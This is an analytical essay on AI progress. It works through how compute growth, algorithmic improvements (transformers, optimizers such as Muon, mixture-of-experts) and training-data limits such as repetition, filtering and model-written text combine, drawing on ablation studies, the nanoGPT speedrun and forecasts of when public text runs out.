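The last column compares the logarithm of each row's effective compute growth with the first row's. It doesn't depend on the exponent or the floor, so it is the most robust part of the calculation. It can also be read as a delay, because progress that takes three years at 15× growth takes about four and a half years at 6× and almost six years at 4×.

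If algorithmic progress also drops to 2× when compute growth does, the loss of progress rises from a third to a half. Algorithmic progress could slow in this way if researchers need growing amounts of compute to find and test better methods.

The 3× for algorithms is an assumption the user of the formula has to supply. Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size and training length while keeping the basic design the same, so their law describes what happens when a laboratory scales up a known method. It has no term for research, so it can't explain how quickly better methods have appeared or show that they will continue to appear.

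### When gains multiply

The scaling law formula directly implies that the gains from some kinds of improvement multiply. Suppose one method makes each parameter as useful as two, and another makes each token as useful as three. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens then behaves as if it had 2N parameters and 3D tokens. Since compute is proportional to N times D, this is the same as having 2 × 3 = 6 times the compute.

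Hardware gains usually multiply with gains in methods. If a new chip performs 1.4 times as many operations a second and a new method needs half as many operations, training becomes 2.8 times as fast, provided the method runs equally well on the new chip.

Two gains multiply if each gives the same factor of improvement with or without the other, and if that factor stays the same as models grow, but either condition can fail.

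Two methods may remove the same waste. Suppose half of a training set consists of near-duplicate pages that teach the model nothing. A filter that deletes them halves the compute needed, and so does a training method that skips text the model already predicts well. Using both still halves the compute only once, so the combined multiplier is 2, not 4. Partial overlap is common enough to matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured combined gain of 7.9× from changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7×.

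Overlap also makes forecasts from past research too optimistic. If a laboratory tests each new idea against an old baseline and multiplies the results, it counts the same saving more than once. Testing each idea on top of all the earlier ones avoids this.

A gain may also depend on scale. The exponents α and β aren't fixed, and Hoffmann and colleagues encouraged researchers to find methods that raise them. Such a method may look useless at small scale, but its multiplier grows with compute. For example, if it raises the exponent on compute from 0.15 to 0.18, its multiplier grows as C^0.2, or about 1.6 times for every tenfold increase in compute.

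Slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress when a method's gains increase with scale. Suppose algorithms appear to improve 3× a year while compute grows 5×, and one existing method has a multiplier that grows with compute as C^0.2. That method contributes 1.38× of the yearly gain because the runs are larger, and new ideas contribute the other 2.17×. If compute growth falls to 2× a year, the existing method contributes only 1.15×, so algorithmic progress falls to 2.5× a year even though researchers are inventing as much as before. Effective compute then grows 5× a year. It would have grown 6× if algorithmic progress had stayed at 3×.

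At large scales, the gain from switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on splitting compute between parameters and training data to that of Hoffmann and colleagues grows with compute. A laboratory following the earlier advice would have put most of its new compute into parameters, moving further from the best split with each larger model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain is still below tenfold across much of the range of compute in current use.

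### Slow stages

Multiplication also fails when the total cost is a sum. The time to train a model is the time spent on arithmetic plus any time the chips spend waiting for data. Faster arithmetic does nothing for the waiting. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the result. If a stage takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

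1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

Asterisk magazine reported soon after GPT-4's release that even the most efficient training runs spent 40% of their time on calls to memory. The figure is old but serves as an example. If the other 60% is arithmetic and the two don't overlap, chips with ten times the arithmetic speed make training only 2.2 times as fast, and infinitely fast arithmetic would make it 2.5 times as fast. Going from ten to twenty times the arithmetic speed makes training just 7% faster, but doubling the speed of both arithmetic and memory doubles the speed of the whole run.

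The slow stage tends to take up more of the total time as the others improve. According to the same article, the peak arithmetic speed of chips had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years, while memory bandwidth had risen only 30-fold. An Amdahl limit holds only until someone speeds up the slow stage, and engineers have responded to this one with faster memory and methods such as FlashAttention, which reads from memory less often.

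A shortage of text would have a similar effect on loss, because the loss formula is also a sum of terms. If a laboratory ran out of new text at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, larger models could reduce only the loss due to limited model size. Even an infinitely large model would remove just a third of Chinchilla's reducible loss with the original constants, or about half with the refitted ones. Kaplan and colleagues also found that returns diminish faster when either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows. Training repeatedly on the same text, or learning more from each token, could loosen this limit.

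Amdahl's law also applies to the time a laboratory takes to develop a model. Suppose a laboratory spends five months on experiments, four on pretraining and three on post-training and safety tests. If AI systems make the experiments ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to 7.5, so development is only 1.6 times as fast. The gain would be larger if the laboratory also used the faster experiments to find better methods. Those methods could reduce the compute needed for pretraining, and that gain would multiply with the gain from faster chips.

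## Controlled experiments on architectures and optimizers

Researchers can measure a new method's compute multiplier by training models with and without it. In an ablation, they start from a working design and remove or replace one component.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from a statistical fit to published results, that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to examine this well-known estimate. If many separate improvements produced the fall, the gains measured for each should multiply to about 22,000, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100.

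### Small changes to a small transformer

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained one with 3.6 million parameters, then swapped in older components one at a time. For each version, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every version could reach. That loss equals the uncertainty of a choice among 200 equally likely tokens, so these models were very weak.

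| Newer component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW as the optimizer instead of the older SGD | 1.7–1.9× |
| Rotary encoding, a way of marking each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

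These gains overlap. Based on the separate ablations, putting four old components back at once should have raised the compute needed about 3.5 times. The actual increase was only 1.33 times according to the fitted curves, or 2.7 times according to individual training runs. This is probably because a modern transformer's parts are suited to each other, so an old part does worse there than it did in its original architecture. Single ablations would therefore overstate what each part contributed.

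Together, the tested changes between a 2012-style network and a modern transformer cut the compute needed by 7.9× at this scale. The team added estimates from other papers for changes it couldn't easily test: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying all of these gives 76×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

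Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A transformer can directly access every earlier token in the passage, and during training it processes all the passage's tokens in parallel.

Gundlach and colleagues trained models of a range of sizes for each design, using the same text and tokenizer. They then fitted a curve of reducible loss against training compute, assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9.

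| Design | Reducible loss falls as |
|---|---|
| LSTM | C^−0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | C^−0.089 |
| Modern transformer | C^−0.093 |

The difference in exponents makes the transformer's advantage grow with scale. To match the loss of a 2017-style transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The compute multiplier, which is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, therefore grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. The full fitted curves give a multiplier of about 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 280 at 10²⁰ and 1,300 at 10²².

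The two transformer exponents are almost equal. Six years of refinements to the components somewhat reduced the compute needed to train transformers but hardly changed how fast they improve as compute grows.

### Model size against training data

The other large gain came from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Chinchilla formula rather than measuring it directly.

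Their equations can be applied to a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The formula puts its reducible loss at 0.34, of which 0.31 is due to limited training. With the corrected balance, a model reaches the same loss using about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, so the multiplier is 18. The same calculation gives 3.4 at 10²² FLOP and 1.2 at 10²⁰, where the two rules nearly agree. The error therefore wasted little compute in 2020 but more as models grew.

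For a model at the 2023 frontier, which the paper sets at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains since 2012 are:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the old balance | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The paper's itemised gains come to 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, compared with 2.8× a year in Ho and colleagues' estimate. This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The paper's abstract gives a higher total of 6,930×.

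The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves by a factor of more than 50,000. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

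The comparison may also have disadvantaged LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning could narrow the gap. The earlier evidence they cite is mixed. A study of speech models found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, while a study of translation models found little difference between designs.

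### The effect of slower compute growth

When a method's advantage grows with compute, algorithms can seem to improve in years when nobody invents anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical world where developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them larger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, a statistical estimate that spans both designs will show a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, all of it due to the transformer.

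The measured rate of efficiency gain therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues measure the efficiency of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers against LSTMs and find a gain of 63% a year. The same models have a constant 2× advantage over ordinary transformers.

Slower compute growth could also slow algorithmic progress, because the measured multipliers grow with compute. If the multiplier over LSTMs grows as C^0.33, cutting compute growth from 5× to 2× a year would reduce algorithmic progress from 3× to 2.2× a year, even if new ideas kept contributing 1.8×. Total yearly progress, in logarithmic terms, would fall to 55% of its earlier rate, compared with 66% if the multiplier did not depend on compute.

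A transformer's scaling law already includes the benefit of switching from LSTMs, so a forecaster who combines it with a rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs counts that benefit twice. In this example, algorithmic progress contributes 1.8× a year for a laboratory that already trains transformers, regardless of how its compute changes.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that a method whose advantage grows with compute is also easier to notice in large experiments. Slower compute growth could therefore delay the discovery of such methods as well as reduce their benefit. But it also points out that past gains at small scales may be a poor guide to what researchers will find at scales nobody has reached.

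### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed 2×, which is probably too low. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest block in most layers with many smaller blocks, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

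DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. At six FLOP per active parameter, training takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same total size would take 4 × 10¹², or 18 times as much. The compute multiplier should instead be measured against a dense model that reaches the same loss as DeepSeek-V3, because one with 671 billion parameters would reach a lower loss. The design doesn't save memory, since the chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

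Published estimates of the multiplier vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues based their 2× on several studies, most of which found a gain of 2× or less. Forethought cites two scaling studies that estimate much larger gains, 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These two studies disagree on the size of the gain, since the higher estimate is for the smaller scale, but both found that the gain grows with compute. If it does, an even larger part of past algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs.

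### Hyper-connections

DeepSeek also tested a more recent change in its December 2025 paper, *mHC*. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running set of numbers that passes through the whole network. Hyper-connections, an earlier idea, split this running set into several parallel streams, and the model learns how to mix them. Unrestricted mixing can amplify the numbers from layer to layer until training becomes unstable. DeepSeek's "manifold-constrained" version prevents this by making every row and column in the matrix of mixing weights sum to one.

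DeepSeek reported that a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams reached a loss 0.021 lower than the standard design's, but took 6.7% longer to train. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the new design scored 51.0 and the standard one 43.8. The advantage in loss was only slightly smaller at 27 billion parameters than at 3 billion. These are DeepSeek's own results, and a laboratory has more reason to tune its new design than its old one.

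### Optimizers under equal tuning

The risk of a badly tuned baseline is best documented for optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes in its parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, keeps running averages for every parameter and scales each parameter's step separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices of parameters and evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it.

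Several papers claim that a new optimizer trains models twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW and tuned all of them equally. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no further change helped. They did this at three model sizes and used the results to predict good settings for a fourth. They defined the speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer used.

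| Model size | Speed-up of the best optimizers over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | up to 1.4× |
| 300 and 520 million | about 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1× |

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lower loss no longer improved benchmark results, with Muon averaging 67.0 and AdamW 67.2. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though that is a long way to extrapolate.

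The claims of 2× speedups came largely from weak baselines. Many papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that changing this setting alone made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that is really 1.1 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW would look 2.2 times as fast against a baseline that wastes half its compute. Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the best values differ. For example, the best weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

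Comparisons between versions of Muon have similar problems. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a version that scales the weight decay instead of keeping it constant. Carefully tuning the constant version removed about 90% of the claimed gain at small scale. But the remaining gain grew from about 10% to 21% of the original gap as active parameters increased eightfold. Both results support testing at several sizes, since a single small test would have overstated the gain and missed its growth.

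The choice of best optimizer can also depend on whether runs are compared at equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons at equal data. At equal training time, AdamW won on language, because the optimizer itself took more than half the training time with the standard Muon code. Better code can remove much of this overhead. Wen and colleagues cite work that cut the extra computation for optimizers of this type to under 10% per step.

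It remains unclear whether Muon's advantage disappears in large models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested models that generate images rather than text. It found that Muon gave lower loss per step at every size from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but its slower steps partly or fully cancelled the gain. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW were better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. Larger models reached that point with fewer tokens per parameter. However, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, chose Muon, so they presumably found it worthwhile at their scale.

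A better optimizer seems to give a gain of 1.1× to 1.4× in most careful tests. Researchers would have to combine about 12 non-overlapping gains of 1.1× every year to sustain algorithmic progress of 3× a year.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a test of whether so many small gains can add up. Contributors race to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that people later reached 79.7 seconds and that an AI system from the company Recursive reached 77.5, almost 35 times as fast as the original 45-minute run.

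The average record up to March 2026 made training about 4.6% faster. Some records gained far more. Adopting a newly released software library for attention, the part of a transformer that uses information from earlier tokens, made training 30% faster in one step. A record can combine several changes, so a single change often saves less time than a record does. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that saved between 0.5 and 4 seconds each. The median saving was 1.5 seconds, or about 1% of the run.

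Each record has to beat the previous one with nearly all the earlier changes still in place, so the 31-fold gain to March 2026 is a measured total rather than a product of separate ablations. It shows that dozens of small improvements can build on each other. Further improvements are becoming costly, though. In July 2026, METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% takes $2,500 of human labour. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two AI agents on a track that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. The best result cut training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%.

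The speedrun's rate of improvement overstates how fast new techniques are being invented. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year, but the first 20 records mostly applied techniques already known elsewhere. METR attributes 6.7× of the gain to imported ideas, 3.0× to adapted ones and 1.6× to ideas invented for the speedrun, including Muon. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post from Gundlach's group, spreads the gain over the years since GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets about 1.6× a year. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer FLOP, so training time is a reasonable stand-in for compute here.

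That rate is close to the 1.58× a year that the group's earlier experiments imply for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the two methods agree less well over the four years they both cover, for which they give 6.8× and 2.9×. The post suggests that some speedrun tricks work only at one scale or exploit details of the contest, and that the earlier experiments may have missed some improvements.

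Results from a model this small can't show which gains would hold in a model thousands of times larger. A second track with a 350-million-parameter model has produced similar but slightly smaller gains, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects that some of the tricks won't scale. The speedrun would also miss any method that helps only in large runs. The public history leaves out failed attempts, so it reveals little about how many ideas researchers must test for each success.

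The contest is also limited by its fixed target. Contestants make catch-up progress by finding ways to reach, with less compute, a loss that models could already reach in 2019. The contest doesn't reward a method that would let a large model reach a lower loss than any before it. All contestants also train on the same text, so the contest can't measure gains from better data. The *dark energy* post estimates, from what is known about GPT-2's training, that better data and better use of it could raise the total gain since 2019 from about 30× to 300×.

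## Experiments on training data

Better methods reduce the compute a model needs, but pretraining also needs text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the amount of text on the web grows about 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining has grown fourfold a year. A lab that runs short of new text can reuse what it has, select it more carefully, or have models write more.

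### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply of public text written by people, and later updated the paper with figures for 2024. They multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, by the average plain text per page, about 7,000 bytes. At roughly four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

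Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text seemed good enough for training, but training on that part several times could make it count for up to five times its size. These two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4× a year. From this trend and a projection of training compute, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single run would use the whole stock of public human-written text in about 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

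In 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* cited the original forecast as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The updated forecast gives a later date, probably partly because experiments had since shown that filtered web pages could be as useful as books and other curated sources.

Dataset sizes since then suggest slower growth than the forecast assumed, but the evidence is limited. Growth of 2.4× a year would put the largest training set at about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens that year to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, twice what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024 and less than a tenth of the effective stock. Other laboratories may have used far more without disclosing it.

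Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using private text would delay the data shortage by only a year and a half, even though social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. It would also raise serious privacy problems. Paying people to write new text is too expensive. Ten million full-time typists would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

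### Reading the same text again

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* is the standard study of repeating training data. It covers more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, trained for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. The model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the model trained entirely on new text.

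The paper fits a formula in which repeated text gradually loses its value. If a dataset has U tokens and the model rereads it R times after the first pass, the training is worth D′ tokens of new text:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* sets how quickly the value decays, and the fit puts it at about 15. The formula then gives:

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of new text | Average value of a token read |
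|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times the dataset | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6 times | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 37% |
| No limit | 16 times | approaches zero |

The same study also found that mixing Python code into the training text doubled the effective number of tokens, even when the tests covered only ordinary language.

Too many passes over the training data make a model overfit, meaning it learns that particular text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text. The formula does not account for this, since it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. The study's runs of 44 passes ended with much higher losses than the formula predicted. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that loss eventually rises with repetition.

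*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla loss formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is P·R·N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Repetition therefore raises the loss more for larger models and smaller datasets. The team tested a fuller version by using three formulas to calculate the best use of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 500 million unique tokens, and then training the resulting models.

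| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeated text as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Gradual loss of value | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Overfitting is probably a smaller problem for the largest models, because they have far more text per parameter. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had more than four parameters for every unique token, while MAI-Thinking-1 has about one for every 30. If the simple penalty holds at that scale, it would be over a hundred times smaller for each extra pass. A few passes over good web text therefore look safe, although Lovelace and colleagues' main experiments stopped at a billion parameters.

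### Using more compute on a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens of web text could get with unlimited compute. With the standard recipe, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they could expect was about 3.75.

They first increased weight decay, which limits overfitting, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss then kept falling as the models grew, towards a fitted limit of 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that raising weight decay tenfold cut their overfitting constant by about 70%.

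Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles, groups of models trained on the same text in different orders and from different random starting points, and averaged the models' predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the fitted limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each model learns different patterns in the text. With ever larger models and ensembles, the fitted limit fell to 3.17.

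To express these gains as data efficiency, the team calculated how much more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Best model or ensemble trained | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09× | 2.29× |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75× | 5.17× |

The paper's headline figure is 5.17×, but 3.75× is the better guide because the higher figure comes from fitting curves to the limits of other fitted curves. The gains were similar at every dataset size up to 1.6 billion tokens, but Microsoft's dataset is almost 20,000 times larger.

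These methods need less text but use much more compute. The 3.75× result came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Training all five, at about 16 passes per model, took roughly 10,000 times the compute of Chinchilla-style training on 200 million tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* similarly found that getting the lowest loss from 100 million tokens took around 7,000 times the compute of the best single-pass run.

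An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to use, because every member has to process each question. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run.

The team also tried ensembles on Llama 3.2 3B, a model that Meta had already pretrained. Eight copies, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The paper describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but that is probably too high. About half of the improvement over the default 4-billion-token run came from smaller batches and repeated passes, and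 the 73-billion-token run didn't get the same tuning.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text, get more from repeated text than models that learn to predict the next token.

### Choosing better text

Filtering can save compute when text is plentiful. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a common test for filtering methods. It supplies 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixes the model design and training settings. Researchers can change only the training data, so differences in the results come from the data.

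In the team's 416 baseline experiments, the most effective filter was a simple program that scored pages by their resemblance to chosen examples of good text. At the same training compute, MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the filter. People's judgements of quality helped little in finding useful pages.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the filtered text scored 64% on MMLU. It beat MAP-Neo, the previous best model with public training data, by 6.6 percentage points while using 40% less compute. It came close to Llama 3 8B, which scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. Better data explains only part of that difference in compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B far beyond the compute-optimal point.

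*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a cleaner estimate of the compute saved. It reports on more than 500 models trained on differently selected text and compares the compute each selection needed to reach the same benchmark score. Its method, BETR, ranks web pages by similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10%. On the lightly cleaned DataComp-LM pool, training without further filtering took 4.7 times as much compute as training on BETR's selection, and training with DataComp-LM's own filter took 1.8 times as much. These figures imply that DataComp-LM's filter reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6.

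The saving depends heavily on the task. On a second pool of web text, BETR's multiplier relative to no further filtering was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Filtering probably works best when the knowledge a task requires is concentrated in particular pages.

Strict filtering also becomes less useful as compute grows. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³ FLOP. The transformer's advantage over older networks, by contrast, grew with scale.

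In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of that sample. The strictest filter kept about 14 million tokens. The unfiltered text gave the lowest loss for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered sets than on the unfiltered text.

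Even adding pages with their words in random order improved the large 330-million-parameter model after enough training, perhaps because related words still appeared on the same page. A large model may have enough capacity to learn from poor text without confusing it with good text. False statements that look like reliable text could still do harm, but Mohri and colleagues found few of them in a small check of Common Crawl.

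Filtering training data is still worthwhile at current scales. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

### Are the gains just better benchmark scores?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions the gains from data, suggesting that they probably show up in benchmarks and applications but not in perplexity, and that many come from training on the outputs of stronger models. Its author guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8 in a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, but did not measure this.

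BETR provides a direct test of tuning to benchmarks. Its authors selected text once using the ten benchmarks on which they would score the models, and once using 39 others. These are the results for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the DataComp-LM pool:

| Text selection | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
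| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Part of the gain was specific to the ten benchmarks, since the model whose data matched them did worst on the others, but some of it was general. Without the extra filtering, a model scored 63.3 on the ten benchmarks, so text chosen without reference to them still gave 1.7 of the possible 3.2 points. On the second pool, it gave 1.7 of 2.6. Such text therefore gave between half and two thirds of the measured gain.

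Leaked test questions don't explain the gain either, because removing text that overlapped with the tests changed the average by only 0.2 points. The experiments did not test whether the gains lasted through post-training.

This objection applies less to the ensemble results. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss on new text from the same source and ran no general benchmarks until they had finished. Their best ensemble then beat the best standard model by 9% on average across three benchmarks.

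### Text written by models

Models can also rewrite existing text. Nemotron-CC, the second pool in the BETR experiments, has 6.3 trillion tokens. A language model produced 1.9 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The model rewrote the lowest-quality pages once and the best pages in five styles. With no further filtering, a model trained on this pool averaged 64.9 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for one trained on the DataComp-LM pool. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rephrasing, because Nemotron-CC also had more duplicates removed and its pages were processed differently.

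Rephrasing takes little compute by a large laboratory's standards if a small model does it. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 4 × 10²² FLOP to write 1.9 trillion tokens, plus the compute to read the originals. That is about two thirds of the compute used to train each of the 7-billion-parameter models above, but less than 0.01% of the compute for Grok 4. A laboratory can also reuse the text to train later models.

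When a stronger model writes the training text, the gain is mostly catch-up progress. Kim and colleagues ran a small-scale test of self-distillation, which doesn't use a stronger model. They had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly beat its teacher without outside data, and roughly matched the fitted limit for a single model of any size. Training on a model's own text seems to work somewhat like adding another member to an ensemble.

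Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on successive generations of model-written text produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic writing. Keeping human text in the training data reduces the problem. Training on generated text has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Its effectiveness for general writing is less clear.

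Quantity does not limit training on model-written text. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the estimated number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. Some model-written text will enter future training sets unintentionally as it spreads across the web. Mohri and colleagues expect its share to rise and don't know whether it will do harm.

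### How slower compute growth affects the shortage

Slower compute growth delays the shortage of text, because the text needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square root of compute. The table starts from Grok 4's compute in July 2025, treats all of it as pretraining compute, and uses Villalobos and colleagues' estimates of the compute at which text would run out.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in text needed | Stock used up at 20 tokens per parameter | At 100 tokens per parameter |
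|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.2× | 2028 | early 2027 |
| 3× | 1.7× | 2029 | late 2027 |
| 2× | 1.4× | early 2032 | early 2029 |

The dates would be later still if laboratories put more of their compute into RL, which doesn't use up web text in the same way.

But slower compute growth also delays the most powerful remedies. To use ensembles as heavily as Kim and colleagues did, a laboratory would need about 10,000 times as much compute for the same text. If compute grew 5× a year, reaching that level would take almost six years, and at 2× a year it would take 13. For general web text, the practical options in the next few years are therefore methods that need less compute, such as making a few passes over good pages, adding more code, and rephrasing text.

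Filtering stays useful for longer when compute grows slowly. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered Common Crawl would overtake the filtered version in about 2030 if compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4's level, but not until 2036 if it grew 2× a year.

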